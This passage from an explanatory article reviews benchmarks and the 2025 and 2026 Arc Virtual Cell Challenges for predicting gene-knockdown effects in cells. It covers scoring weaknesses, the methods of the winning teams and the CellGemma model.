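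Two other comparisons in 2026 were much larger. One tested 27 methods on 29 datasets, and the other tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. In both, according to Huang and colleagues, different metrics picked up different biological signals, which makes it hard to name a best method overall.

### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

In a competition, the organisers choose the test and keep the answers, which avoids one weakness of published benchmarks. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held its first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. The institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after knocking down 300 genes, gave participants some of the results, and asked them to predict the rest. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

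The score combined three measures. The first was the average absolute error across all genes, on which almost every model did worse than the baseline. The second was whether a model identified the right genes as rising or falling. The third, the perturbation discrimination score, was based on whether each prediction was closer to the measured response to its own perturbation than to any other measured response.

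Participants found a weakness in the discrimination score. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted change p and the measured change y over all genes. If every predicted change is larger than the measured one, then

|p − y| = |p| − sign(p) × y.

The first term is the same for every measured response the prediction is compared with, so only the direction of each predicted change affects the ranking. Exaggerating every prediction could therefore raise the score. It would also increase the absolute error, but the rules did not penalise a team for doing worse than the baseline on that measure.

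The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a pretrained single-cell model with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training experiments. They reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". The third-placed team used no foundation model. It averaged the responses to the same knockdown in other cell lines, giving more weight to similar lines, and then adjusted the average to the stem cells.

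Simple methods also did well further down the leaderboard. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a model from 1970 led for a while and finished 15th. In *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, the participant pablormier describes a model that took minutes to train and complains that the field lacks robust and biologically meaningful measures.

A deep network from Altos Labs did win the prize for all-round performance, which Arc added during the competition because teams were ignoring the absolute error. The network had the best average rank on seven measures among the 50 entries that did best on the original three. Altos pretrained it on about 7 million cells, some from its own perturbation screens, and then fine-tuned it on data chosen to match the contest's stem cells and target genes.

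### Unseen cell lines in 2026

The second competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set out the task before the contest. Participants had to predict the effects of knockdowns in six cell lines, three for practice and three for the final ranking. For each line they received measurements of undisturbed cells and a list of target genes, but no measured response to any knockdown. They could train on any other data. The final score combined six measures.

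Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced its victory in November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives the scores and the leading methods.

| Team | Score | Main basis of its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina | 0.4399 | The company's own atlas of perturbed cells from more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public sets of perturbation responses |
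| X-team, from Xaira Therapeutics | 0.3263 | A foundation model combined with measured knockdowns |

Only 0.0198 points separated second place from seventh. According to DeepTech深科技, Arc found that changing only how a model turned its predicted averages into individual cells could move the score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place. The ranking of the teams behind Illumina is therefore weak evidence of which of them understood the biology best.

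The top five teams all started from responses measured in other cells and adapted them to the new cell line. Illumina used a statistical method to set how much weight to give each earlier experiment. FlowState, two independent researchers with no laboratory and no pretrained foundation model, put much of their effort into making data from 128 studies comparable. X-team combined the output of its foundation model, trained on more than 37 million cells, with measured knockdowns and then corrected the result statistically.

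Such data were available for nearly every target. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 had already been knocked down in public K562 screens, and 298 in screens of two other cell lines. The contest therefore mostly tested whether known causal effects carry over to a new population, which is a question about their domain of validity. It hardly tested whether a model could predict the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody had perturbed.

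The models were better at predicting what cell lines have in common than how they differ. Arc examined the ten best models on the practice lines and found that their predictions for the same knockdown in different lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the real responses. Measurement noise may account for part of the gap, since it makes even identical responses look different. But David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory board, said at the award event that the models did not yet add much beyond what could be read directly from another cell line's measurements.

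The models also predicted too many changes. In the practice data, a knockdown typically changed between 22 and 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500 and X-team's between 122 and 136. In the final test, the models did worst on U-87MG, a brain tumour cell line in which a typical knockdown changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines. Measurements of the undisturbed tumour cells were evidently not enough to predict their response.

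### A deep model that beats the mean

The language model CellGemma is the strongest counterexample to the results of the early benchmarks. Wang and colleagues compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings, including unseen genes, drugs, cell types and patients. CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, measured by the correlation between predicted and real changes in expression. The mean baseline recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

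CellGemma's design follows from the dispute over measurement. The model learns to predict how far each response departs from the population average, so reproducing the average does not help it. The shared response alone is therefore unlikely to explain its lead.

The source of the improvement is less clear. CellGemma learned from more than 564 million single-cell profiles and thousands of measured perturbations, and it also used information from a knowledge graph of how genes relate to each other. An overall score cannot separate these contributions. Training one copy without the large collection of profiles, and another with the profiles but far fewer perturbations, would show how much of the 16-point lead depends on experiments already run.
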